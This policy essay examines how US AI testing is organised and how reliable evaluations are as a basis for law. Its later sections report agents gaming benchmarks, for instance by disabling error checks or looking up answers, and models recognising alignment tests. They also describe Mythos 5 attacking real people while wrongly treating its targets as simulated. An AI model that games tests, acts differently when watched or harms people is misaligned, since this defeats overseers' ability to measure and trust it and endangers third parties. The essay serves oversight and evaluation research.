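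Assigning auditors is the most valuable part of the clearinghouse idea. Suppose there are five accredited firms and one writes a damning report. A developer that chooses its own auditor can hire one of the other four next time. If the clearinghouse picks auditors at random, the strict firm still has a one-in-five chance of getting the next job, so being honest doesn't reduce its chance of getting more work. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on frontier models, would license verifiers but still let each developer pick its own. Congress could add random assignment to that bill without creating the rest of the clearinghouse.

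Garcia and Siegel Singh rely on private auditors partly because they expect independent federal agencies to grow weaker. They cite *Loper Bright*, in which the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to fire a member of the FTC. But the clearinghouse that accredits and assigns the auditors would itself be federal, so a president who could pressure an agency's testers could also pressure the clearinghouse. Private auditors still offer some protection, since officials would have to pressure several firms instead of one laboratory.

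The fee is also optional, so a developer worried about its results can decline to pay it. If six developers each needed three audits a year at $1 million apiece, the fees would total $18 million, nearly twice the Center's budget. Each additional firm with access to unreleased models would give thieves another place to steal them from. An auditor assigned a company's model for the first time may spend weeks learning what the previous year's auditor already knew.

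A third proposal would instead strengthen the government's own testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* calls for a new federally funded laboratory to serve the Commerce Department. The laboratory could compete with industry for staff, which ordinary government offices struggle to do. It would both evaluate models and develop the benchmarks behind international standards, so the proposal would add people and money without separating testing from standard-setting.

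### How other safety systems divide the work

Many people who want independent AI testing point to older industries. Those industries divide the four jobs in quite different ways:

| System | Writes the standard | Runs the test | Judges the result | Publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car safety | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Carmakers; NHTSA also has cars tested | Carmakers certify their own cars; NHTSA can order a recall | NHTSA, including star ratings |
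| Medical devices | Mostly standards bodies whose work the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognizes | The manufacturer or a laboratory it hires | The FDA | The FDA, usually in summary |
| Cloud security (FedRAMP) | NIST writes the security controls | An accredited assessor that the cloud company usually hires | Federal officials | FedRAMP lists approved services |

Crash testing is the most popular comparison. According to ABC News, NHTSA crashes cars with dummies inside, analyzes the data, shares it with the public and sets national standards. Few people object to one agency doing all four jobs. However, American carmakers don't need NHTSA's approval to sell a new model. They certify that it meets the standards, and the agency checks some cars afterward. The United States therefore largely relies on a carmaker's own assessment for the legal decision to put a car on sale, although Garcia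 and Siegel Singh write as though no country would.

The arrangement works for cars because NHTSA can buy them from dealers, as can the insurance industry, which pays for its own crash tests. A bad rating also harms only the manufacturer. The arrangement works reasonably well for AI models already on sale, but it fails for unreleased models, which the Center can examine only with the developer's permission. It also fails for some kinds of results, because publishing the steps a model took to break into a network might help a criminal. And developers can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

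The FDA separates these jobs more. A company that makes an insulin pump tests it, often against a standard from an outside body, and the FDA decides whether it may be sold. For some lower-risk devices, an accredited private firm can do the first review, but the FDA still makes the decision. Congress has also let the agency charge manufacturers for reviews since 2002, so fees can pay for government reviews as well as private audits.

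The FDA's approach depends on its legal power to reject a device and on the device having a stated purpose, and AI testing lacks both. Reviewers can check whether an insulin pump delivers the right dose to people with diabetes. A general-purpose AI model has no single intended use to test against, because it might write a wedding speech, a tax return or an attack on a hospital's computers. An FDA-style review would fit an AI system that reads X-rays much better than the model behind a chatbot.

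FedRAMP is the closest match to Liu's proposal, since outside assessors examine a service and officials decide whether to approve it. It already covers AI companies. In November 2026, the AI search company Perplexity became the first to complete the full version of 20x, a faster FedRAMP process, at roughly the old "moderate" security level (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*).

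But Perplexity's certificate covers how well the service protects government information. A chatbot could encrypt every file and still explain how to culture a pathogen. The FedRAMP controls are also public, so a cloud company can prepare for them and challenge an assessor who misreads one, while a developer can't do either with the NSA's classified threshold. Under FedRAMP, the company usually also pays its assessor, which is the conflict of interest that the clearinghouse is meant to remove.

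### The Center's money and leadership

Dividing the jobs would accomplish little if the bodies doing them lacked the resources to do them well. The Center gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried on November 8, 2026.

The Center appears not to publish a current headcount, but the Associated Press called it "tiny" and reported that staff had left. The budget puts a rough ceiling on its size. If each technical employee cost $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and office space, $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

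Its leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April, the administration hired a director and fired him within days. Chris Fall, whom MeriTalk identified as an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, took over and resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the Center's connection to the White House had also become closer, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still work at the Center, and the White House didn't respond to specific questions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials that spring to help manage the Center, which fits the claim, but neither report includes a written order.

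Critics worry that officials could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Siegel Singh said the hope was to have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the Center more prominence and perhaps more funding.

The second argument has some merit. Under the June order, NIST has no say in which models the NSA designates, and an independent testing unit can have no effect if nobody in the White House listens to it. But the benefits are hard to see so far. The Center's budget was still $10 million in November, and the bill that would authorize $20 million came from Congress.

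An informal reporting line is also a poor way to gain influence. If a White House official called to ask the Center to drop a paragraph, there might be no record of the request. The House bill that would write the Center into law offers a better way, because it would give the director an official seat in AI policy discussions. A rule that the director alone approves technical findings would further protect the Center from such pressure.

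### When the Center stopped publishing test results

The Associated Press reported in November that the Center had stopped publishing its research. The public record is more complicated:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | The Wall Street Journal reports an instruction to pause public reports on model reviews |
| June 26 | A Republican senator asks the White House to let the Center publish |
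| July 17 | The Center releases its assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| July 23 | The Center and the British institute publish a test of another Chinese model, Kimi K3 |
| August | Members of Congress ask why the reports have stopped |
| October 16 | The Center, the NSA and CISA publish ten practices for handling AI incidents |
| November 24 | The Center releases draft guidance on uplift studies |

The June instruction came from Trump administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarized the Journal's report. The pause was to last while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. Officials reportedly wanted it because they were concerned that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Center was expected to keep testing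 models internally. Some officials reportedly complained that the order gave a new group work the Center was already doing.

NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that the pause was only partial, if the Journal described it correctly. The Center finished the assessment on July 8 and released it nine days later. The report even included cyber scores for Mythos Preview, a version of the model that had caused the alarm.

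Officials most likely held back reports focused on American models but allowed reports on Chinese ones, which the AI Action Plan had specifically called for the Center to publish. Such a pause would have had little visible effect, since the Center had apparently published no report focused on an American model since late 2024. Officials may also have relaxed the instruction. Senator Ted Budd (2026) of North Carolina wrote to Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios three weeks before the GLM-5.2 report came out, but there is no public evidence that his letter led them to relax the instruction.

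The Center published its last model assessment on July 23. In early December, about four and a half months later, NIST's list of AI news showed no new ones, though the Center had continued to publish guidance.

No official has publicly explained the gap. The reason reported in June would explain it only until early August, when the White House finished its testing framework. Fall's resignation and the staff shortage could also have delayed reports. The gap may even be partly normal. The Center appears to have published only one assessment between its DeepSeek reports of September 30, 2025 and May 1, 2026, so at least one earlier gap must have lasted three and a half months or more. Scheduling will be a much less plausible explanation if several more months pass without an assessment.

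### Which results should be public

Budd supported the NSA's role but wanted the Center to publish as much as possible. He argued in his letter that published findings help other researchers, and that reports on DeepSeek's security flaws had let American businesses avoid unsafe products.

The case for publishing test results is strongest when a model's weights are already public. Criminals can download GLM-5.2 and find out what it can do, so they learn little from a published score. A hospital's technology department has much less time to experiment, and it benefits from knowing that the model will help write attacks on browsers. Secrecy is easier to defend for an unreleased American model, because a foreign government could use a score to decide which company to steal from. That reason weakens once the company puts the model on sale. A sensible rule would be to publish scores by the time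 of release, withhold the test tasks and the details of any attack, and require a written reason for keeping anything else secret.

NIST, the NSA and CISA recommend ten practices to developers of AI agents, the last of which is to share information about incidents publicly. However, the results of the NSA's own tests under the June order remain secret.

A body that designs tests, runs them and publishes the results can still admit a serious mistake, as the British institute did in August 2026. It disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people and organizations, and it paused its riskiest cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) then explained the institute's changes, including tighter control of internet access and live monitoring, so that other testers could use the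 lessons. If a classified test went wrong in the same way, other laboratories might repeat the error because they hadn't been told about it.

The administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models before release, but it had reversed that request by October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph. A second government that runs its own tests and can publish the results is probably the best protection now available against the US withholding a result, though this depends on developers continuing to share their models.

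Americans have had less success getting information from their own government. In September, Hale's (2026) *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reported that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies over the secrecy of the testing framework. The two sides reached an agreement that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* later reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents anyway. The refusal came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross leads.

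Developers' behavior would be the best evidence on whether publishing results does harm. The case for secrecy would be stronger if Anthropic or OpenAI had given the Center less access after it published their models' cyber scores in July. There is no public sign that either did, and by August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the Center more money and support. Evidence that attackers had used a published assessment to choose or misuse a model would also count heavily against publication.

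A trial could show whether the NSA needs an outside assessor. A cleared laboratory could repeat the tests behind each designation without seeing the agency's conclusions, and both could report how often they disagreed. Ten models would be too few, because even if the two agreed on all of them, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be as high as 26 percent. Agreement on 30 out of 30 models would lower that limit to about 10 percent. The laboratory could reach 30 models sooner by including older ones that the NSA has already judged.

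## Whether the tests are good enough to be required by law

Even a well-funded, independent tester can report only what its tests measure. Today's methods are good enough to justify a law that requires testing frontier models and reporting the results. They are rarely good enough to justify requiring a general-purpose model to pass a test before release, because a bad result is much stronger evidence of danger than a good result is of safety.

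### What a legal test has to do

A test that a regulator uses to keep a product off the market must be more reliable than one used in research, where a team can publish a rough result, explain its doubts and correct it later. Two competent laboratories should reach the same verdict on the same model, or the company will cite the more favorable result in court. The test also has to work when the developer knows the rules and wants to pass. Because the regulator must turn a score into a yes or a no, someone has to decide in advance how much uncertainty is acceptable.

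In 2025 the Center discovered that its staff had been giving models internet access on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repair, while other evaluators had not. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that the staff learned this from transcripts the other evaluators had posted, because the test's documentation had no clear rule on internet access. Without anyone breaking a rule, the same model could have scored above a legal limit in one laboratory and below it in another.

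Developers who know what a test contains can also tailor their models to it. NIST (2026) took comments until October 6 on AI 200-2, draft guidance on fitting an evaluation to a particular use. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, noted that the draft discusses Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can become less useful once it is a target. If a law listed 40 hacking tasks that no model may solve, a developer could train its model to fail those 40 tasks without reducing its underlying hacking ability.

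### What 300 clean trials prove

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a harmful request one time and answer it the next. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, notes that generative AI techniques come by default with no guarantee of correctness or safety. Testers therefore have to estimate how often a model fails by examining a sample of its responses.

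Suppose a law lets a model's safeguards fail on at most 1 percent of dangerous requests. A laboratory sends 300 such requests and the model refuses them all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − p)^300. At 95 percent confidence, the laboratory can rule out any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5 percent. The highest rate it can't rule out is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

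The model only just meets the limit. A perfect score on 300 requests is still consistent with 10,000 failures in a million.

| Trials with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Running three million short questions might be affordable, but three million agent tasks at $10 each would cost $30 million, and no laboratory could run an uplift study with three million volunteers.

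A zero-failure rule would also reject many models that meet the legal limit. A model that fails once in 200 requests fails half as often as the law allows, but it has a 78 percent chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. The regulator could allow one failure, but the laboratory would then need about 470 trials to show that a model meets the same limit.

Retests cause the opposite problem by making it easier for a model to pass by luck. A model that fails exactly 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the developer can run the 300-trial test 20 times and submit the best result, the chance of at least one clean run rises above 60 percent. A legal test therefore has to count every run.

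### Why the trials are rarely independent

The formula assumes that each trial tells the laboratory something new. In practice, testers write a limited number of requests and repeat or reword them. If a model refuses a request once, it will probably refuse it again, so the tenth repeat adds little. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this:

effective trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (repeats − 1) × correlation)

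If the laboratory used 30 requests ten times each, and the correlation between repeats was 0.5, its 300 trials would give about as much information as 55 independent ones. The highest plausible failure rate would then be about 5 percent instead of 1 percent.

Failures in real use are not independent either. Someone who finds a wording that defeats a safeguard can post it online, and every copy of the model has the same weakness. Attackers also search for weak points, so their requests will differ from those used in the laboratory. Repeating the original 30 requests any number of times would not show how the model handles a kind of attack they left out.

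*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), NIST's statistical guidance numbered AI 800-3, addresses part of this problem. It distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. Generalized accuracy would nearly always be the relevant measure for a law, because criminals won't limit themselves to the questions on the test.

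NIST's *New Report* summarizes a comparison of methods for estimating models' performance on a benchmark's fixed questions and on the wider population of questions. The comparison used 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks. According to the summary, some pairs of models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. A regulator who overlooked this distinction might approve one model and reject another because of which questions the benchmark happened to include.

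AI 800-3 recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency in repeated answers to the same question, which an average hides. A set of AI models averaged roughly 83 percent on two tasks, one about reading tables and one about judging whether arguments are valid. On the table task, the models answered the same question more consistently, and more of the variation came from differences between questions. Inconsistent answers are much harder for a developer to fix than consistent errors, which can be traced to particular questions.

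The method gives more precise estimates than simple averages, but it relies on more assumptions about the data, which a company's lawyers could dispute. The study also found that question writers' ratings of how hard science questions were were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for the models. A committee of experts may therefore be poor at judging which tasks belong in a legal test.

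### When models cheat

A test result can be statistically precise and still measure the wrong thing. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe an AI tool the Center built to search its old test records for solutions that exploited a gap between what a task was meant to measure and how the testers had set it up. Sometimes a model found the answer somewhere it shouldn't have looked, and sometimes it satisfied the automatic scoring program without doing the task.

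| Test | What models did | Records with a success due to cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, hacking challenges | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | Disabled the checks that would have shown an error | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on known flaws | Crashed the server with a generic attack instead of using the flaw | 4.8% |

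Most of these rates are too low to matter much in research, but 4.8 percent could change a legal outcome. Suppose a law classifies a model as dangerous if it solves at least 50 of 100 tasks. A model that solves 47 properly and cheats on five others would be classified as dangerous. The regulator might still be right to worry, since crashing a hospital's server is an attack even if the model ignored the intended flaw, but the test would have measured something different from what the law specified.

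The Center's coding tests now run fully offline, and its cyber tests allow internet access only for installing software and visiting approved websites. It has also rewritten unclear instructions and recommends using AI systems to screen the transcripts, with people checking the results. But human attackers use the internet too, and if testers forbid legitimate methods, they may underestimate what the model could do outside the laboratory.

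Models may cheat more as they improve. NIST's *Background* to the Center's findings lists earlier cases of cheating. In one, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models "impossible" versions of common tests, which a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, found that scores fell by about 15 percent when it blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the test questions.

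### When models suspect a test

Cheating tends to make a model look more capable than it is, while recognizing a safety test may make it look safer than it is. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

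Suppose an AI agent breaks its operator's rules in 1 percent of tasks when it suspects a test and 5 percent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 96 percent of the time, the laboratory will measure a rate of about 1.2 percent:

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 5% = 1.16%

In ordinary work, where the agent rarely has that suspicion, the rate would be close to 5 percent. Running ten times as many trials would make the laboratory's estimate more precise, but it would not correct for the difference between the test and ordinary work.

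The 96 percent figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently because of its suspicion. Anthropic's own audit came closer to measuring that effect. Investigators examined the model's internal activity, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test had affected a concrete choice. The score was high enough to indicate an effect in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. But in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complained that the company gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness improved or worsened the model's behavior, or by how much.

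A model's belief that it is in a simulation can make its behavior worse. In the British institute's July 2026 incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

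A regulator should follow that advice, and so should give misconduct more weight than good behavior when a model suspects it is being tested. Misconduct is still a reason to act, but good behavior is only weak evidence that the model will behave well elsewhere.

### Best performance and consistent performance

Most published scores are averages or the best of several tries, and neither shows how often a model will fail a user. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between such scores and reliability with 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google team arranged the questions in groups of four close variants and gave them to 18 models.

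The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Some drop was inevitable, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right 89 percent of the time. Among all 18 models, the gap between best and consistent performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

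These figures probably exaggerate how often the models fail on everyday easy questions, because the team built each group from a question that at least one of five models had already gotten wrong. The exam doesn't test for danger, but the same arithmetic applies to safeguards. If a model refuses a dangerous request 97 percent of the time and its refusals are independent, someone who asks 25 times has a 53 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

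A law would therefore need different scores for different purposes. To judge whether a model can help make a weapon, the regulator should look at its best performance, since an attacker can keep trying until the model gives a good answer. To judge the model's safeguards, the regulator should look at how consistently they work.

### When testers get too little out of a model

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, weak tools or too little time. Evaluators call the second case "under-elicitation," and the Center encountered it with GLM-5.2's mathematics scores. Criminals may spend months finding the best way to use a model that a government laboratory had for four weeks.

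A poor score therefore shows the minimum a model can do. Finding the maximum is much harder. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried to find it for Claude Mythos 5 using 38 of its own hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could, and METR concluded that it could not set an upper limit without writing more hard tasks.

In November, METR (2026) published its assessment of the later Mythos 5.2. METR was uncertain but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. It based this on access through Anthropic's interface and some information from the company, which could also review and edit the text before METR approved it. A careful judgment like this helps an official decide what to investigate, but it would be a weak basis for a fine because another qualified evaluator could reasonably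 disagree.

If the law set a passing score and developers ran the tests, under-elicitation would get worse. A company that wanted a low score on a hacking test could give the model fewer attempts or an awkward set of tools and still report every result truthfully. A legal test would have to specify how hard testers must try to draw out the model's abilities, including whether they should fine-tune it or remove its refusals. Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network on AI measurement, covers elicitation but leaves out red-teaming, the interpretation of results and the special problems of testing agents.

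### What NIST's guidance covers

The Center's main guidance on running tests, AI 800-2, was apparently still a draft in December 2026. It covers automated benchmarks, which NIST recommends particularly when evaluators are short of time, expertise or money. Evaluators following the draft would define what they want to learn and choose a benchmark that fits. They would then design and run the test, check it for errors, estimate the uncertainty and limit their claims to what the results support. NIST also encourages them to consider releasing transcripts, which would help outsiders spot cheating.

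NIST's AI 800-2 draft focuses more on what models can do than on how reliably they do it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes research that tested 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but a combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability barely improved. The researchers ran each task five times and want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

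They also found that errors in an answer key can badly distort some reliability measures. If a model confidently gives the right answer but the key is wrong, the test will record the model as overconfident.

The Princeton researchers point out that aircraft systems must meet reliability targets that depend on how bad a failure would be, and they suggest using reliability thresholds to inform decisions about deploying AI. Another comment, The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), asked NIST to address evaluation for certification. Neither AI 800-2 nor AI 800-3 sets a passing score that a regulator could use. AI 800-3 is final, but it demonstrates its methods on question sets, not on agents with tools.

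In a draft account of its AI measurement work, NIST said it did not believe a single meaningful measure of all current AI was possible. Its ARIA program is meant to combine several kinds of evidence about an AI system, but when NIST reported on the pilot in November 2025, it was still developing ways to track measurement uncertainty.

### Whether mandates should wait for better tests

One conclusion is that Congress should wait. A bad test written into law could stay there for years, and a company whose model passed could use the result to reassure customers and courts. Test methods are also improving without a mandate. In October 2026, through a partnership with the Center, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge chemistry risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

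The opposite conclusion is that mandates produce better tests. The Center found the cheating because it could search its own transcripts, and it found the disagreement over internet access because other evaluators had published theirs. A law that required access to every frontier model and a common format for records would give testers far more of this material.

NIST's history with face recognition partly supports both conclusions. Before 2001, government programs tested face recognition software by agreement with its developers. After the September 11 attacks, Congress called for a technology standard, developed through NIST, for verifying visa applicants' identities. A large face recognition test in 2002 helped NIST respond. The mandate gave the measurement work a customer and a deadline but did not make every developer take part.

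Later rounds remained voluntary. NIST ran the companies' software on photographs they had not seen and published each company's results under its name. The most accurate software failed to find a matching photograph in 4 percent of searches in 2014 and 0.2 percent in 2018. In 2019, NIST reported that many programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Regular public testing had revealed this serious disparity, and buyers could see which products had a smaller one.

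Face recognition, however, is much easier to test than a frontier model. The 2018 test used 26.6 million photographs, enough to measure very rare errors, and each search had a known right answer. The software also couldn't recognize a test and change its behavior. The precedent is good evidence for requiring access and publishing results, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a passing score would work for a chatbot or an agent.

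### Which duties today's methods can support

| Duty | Can current methods support it? | What the law should require |
|---|---|---|
| To test | Yes | Tests for named kinds of risk, with outside access, enough time and good tools; officials choose and replace the benchmarks |
| To report | Yes | Every run, with the number of attempts, tools, safeguards, uncertainty, and any signs of cheating or test awareness |
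| To pass | Only for some narrow systems | A limit on errors, measured on a large random sample of real cases with known answers |

The case for the reporting duty is the strongest because reports are useful even when a test is flawed. A researcher who learns that a model had internet access, or that it suspected it was being tested in most runs, can later adjust how they interpret the results.

A passing score could work for a benefits-fraud classifier that an agency wants to buy. The agency can test the classifier on thousands of past claims and set a maximum rate of false accusations. There is no comparable fixed set of cases for testing a model that answers any question and uses any tool.

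Regulators could still act on a bad result from a frontier model without setting a passing score. If an agent breaks out of its test network in three of ten runs, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent, and even 7 percent would be alarming. A law could require the developer to fix the problem or, as some bills propose, let an official block the release, and it could give the developer a chance to challenge the evidence. It would also need to require a minimum effort to find failures, or a developer could avoid a bad result by not looking very hard.
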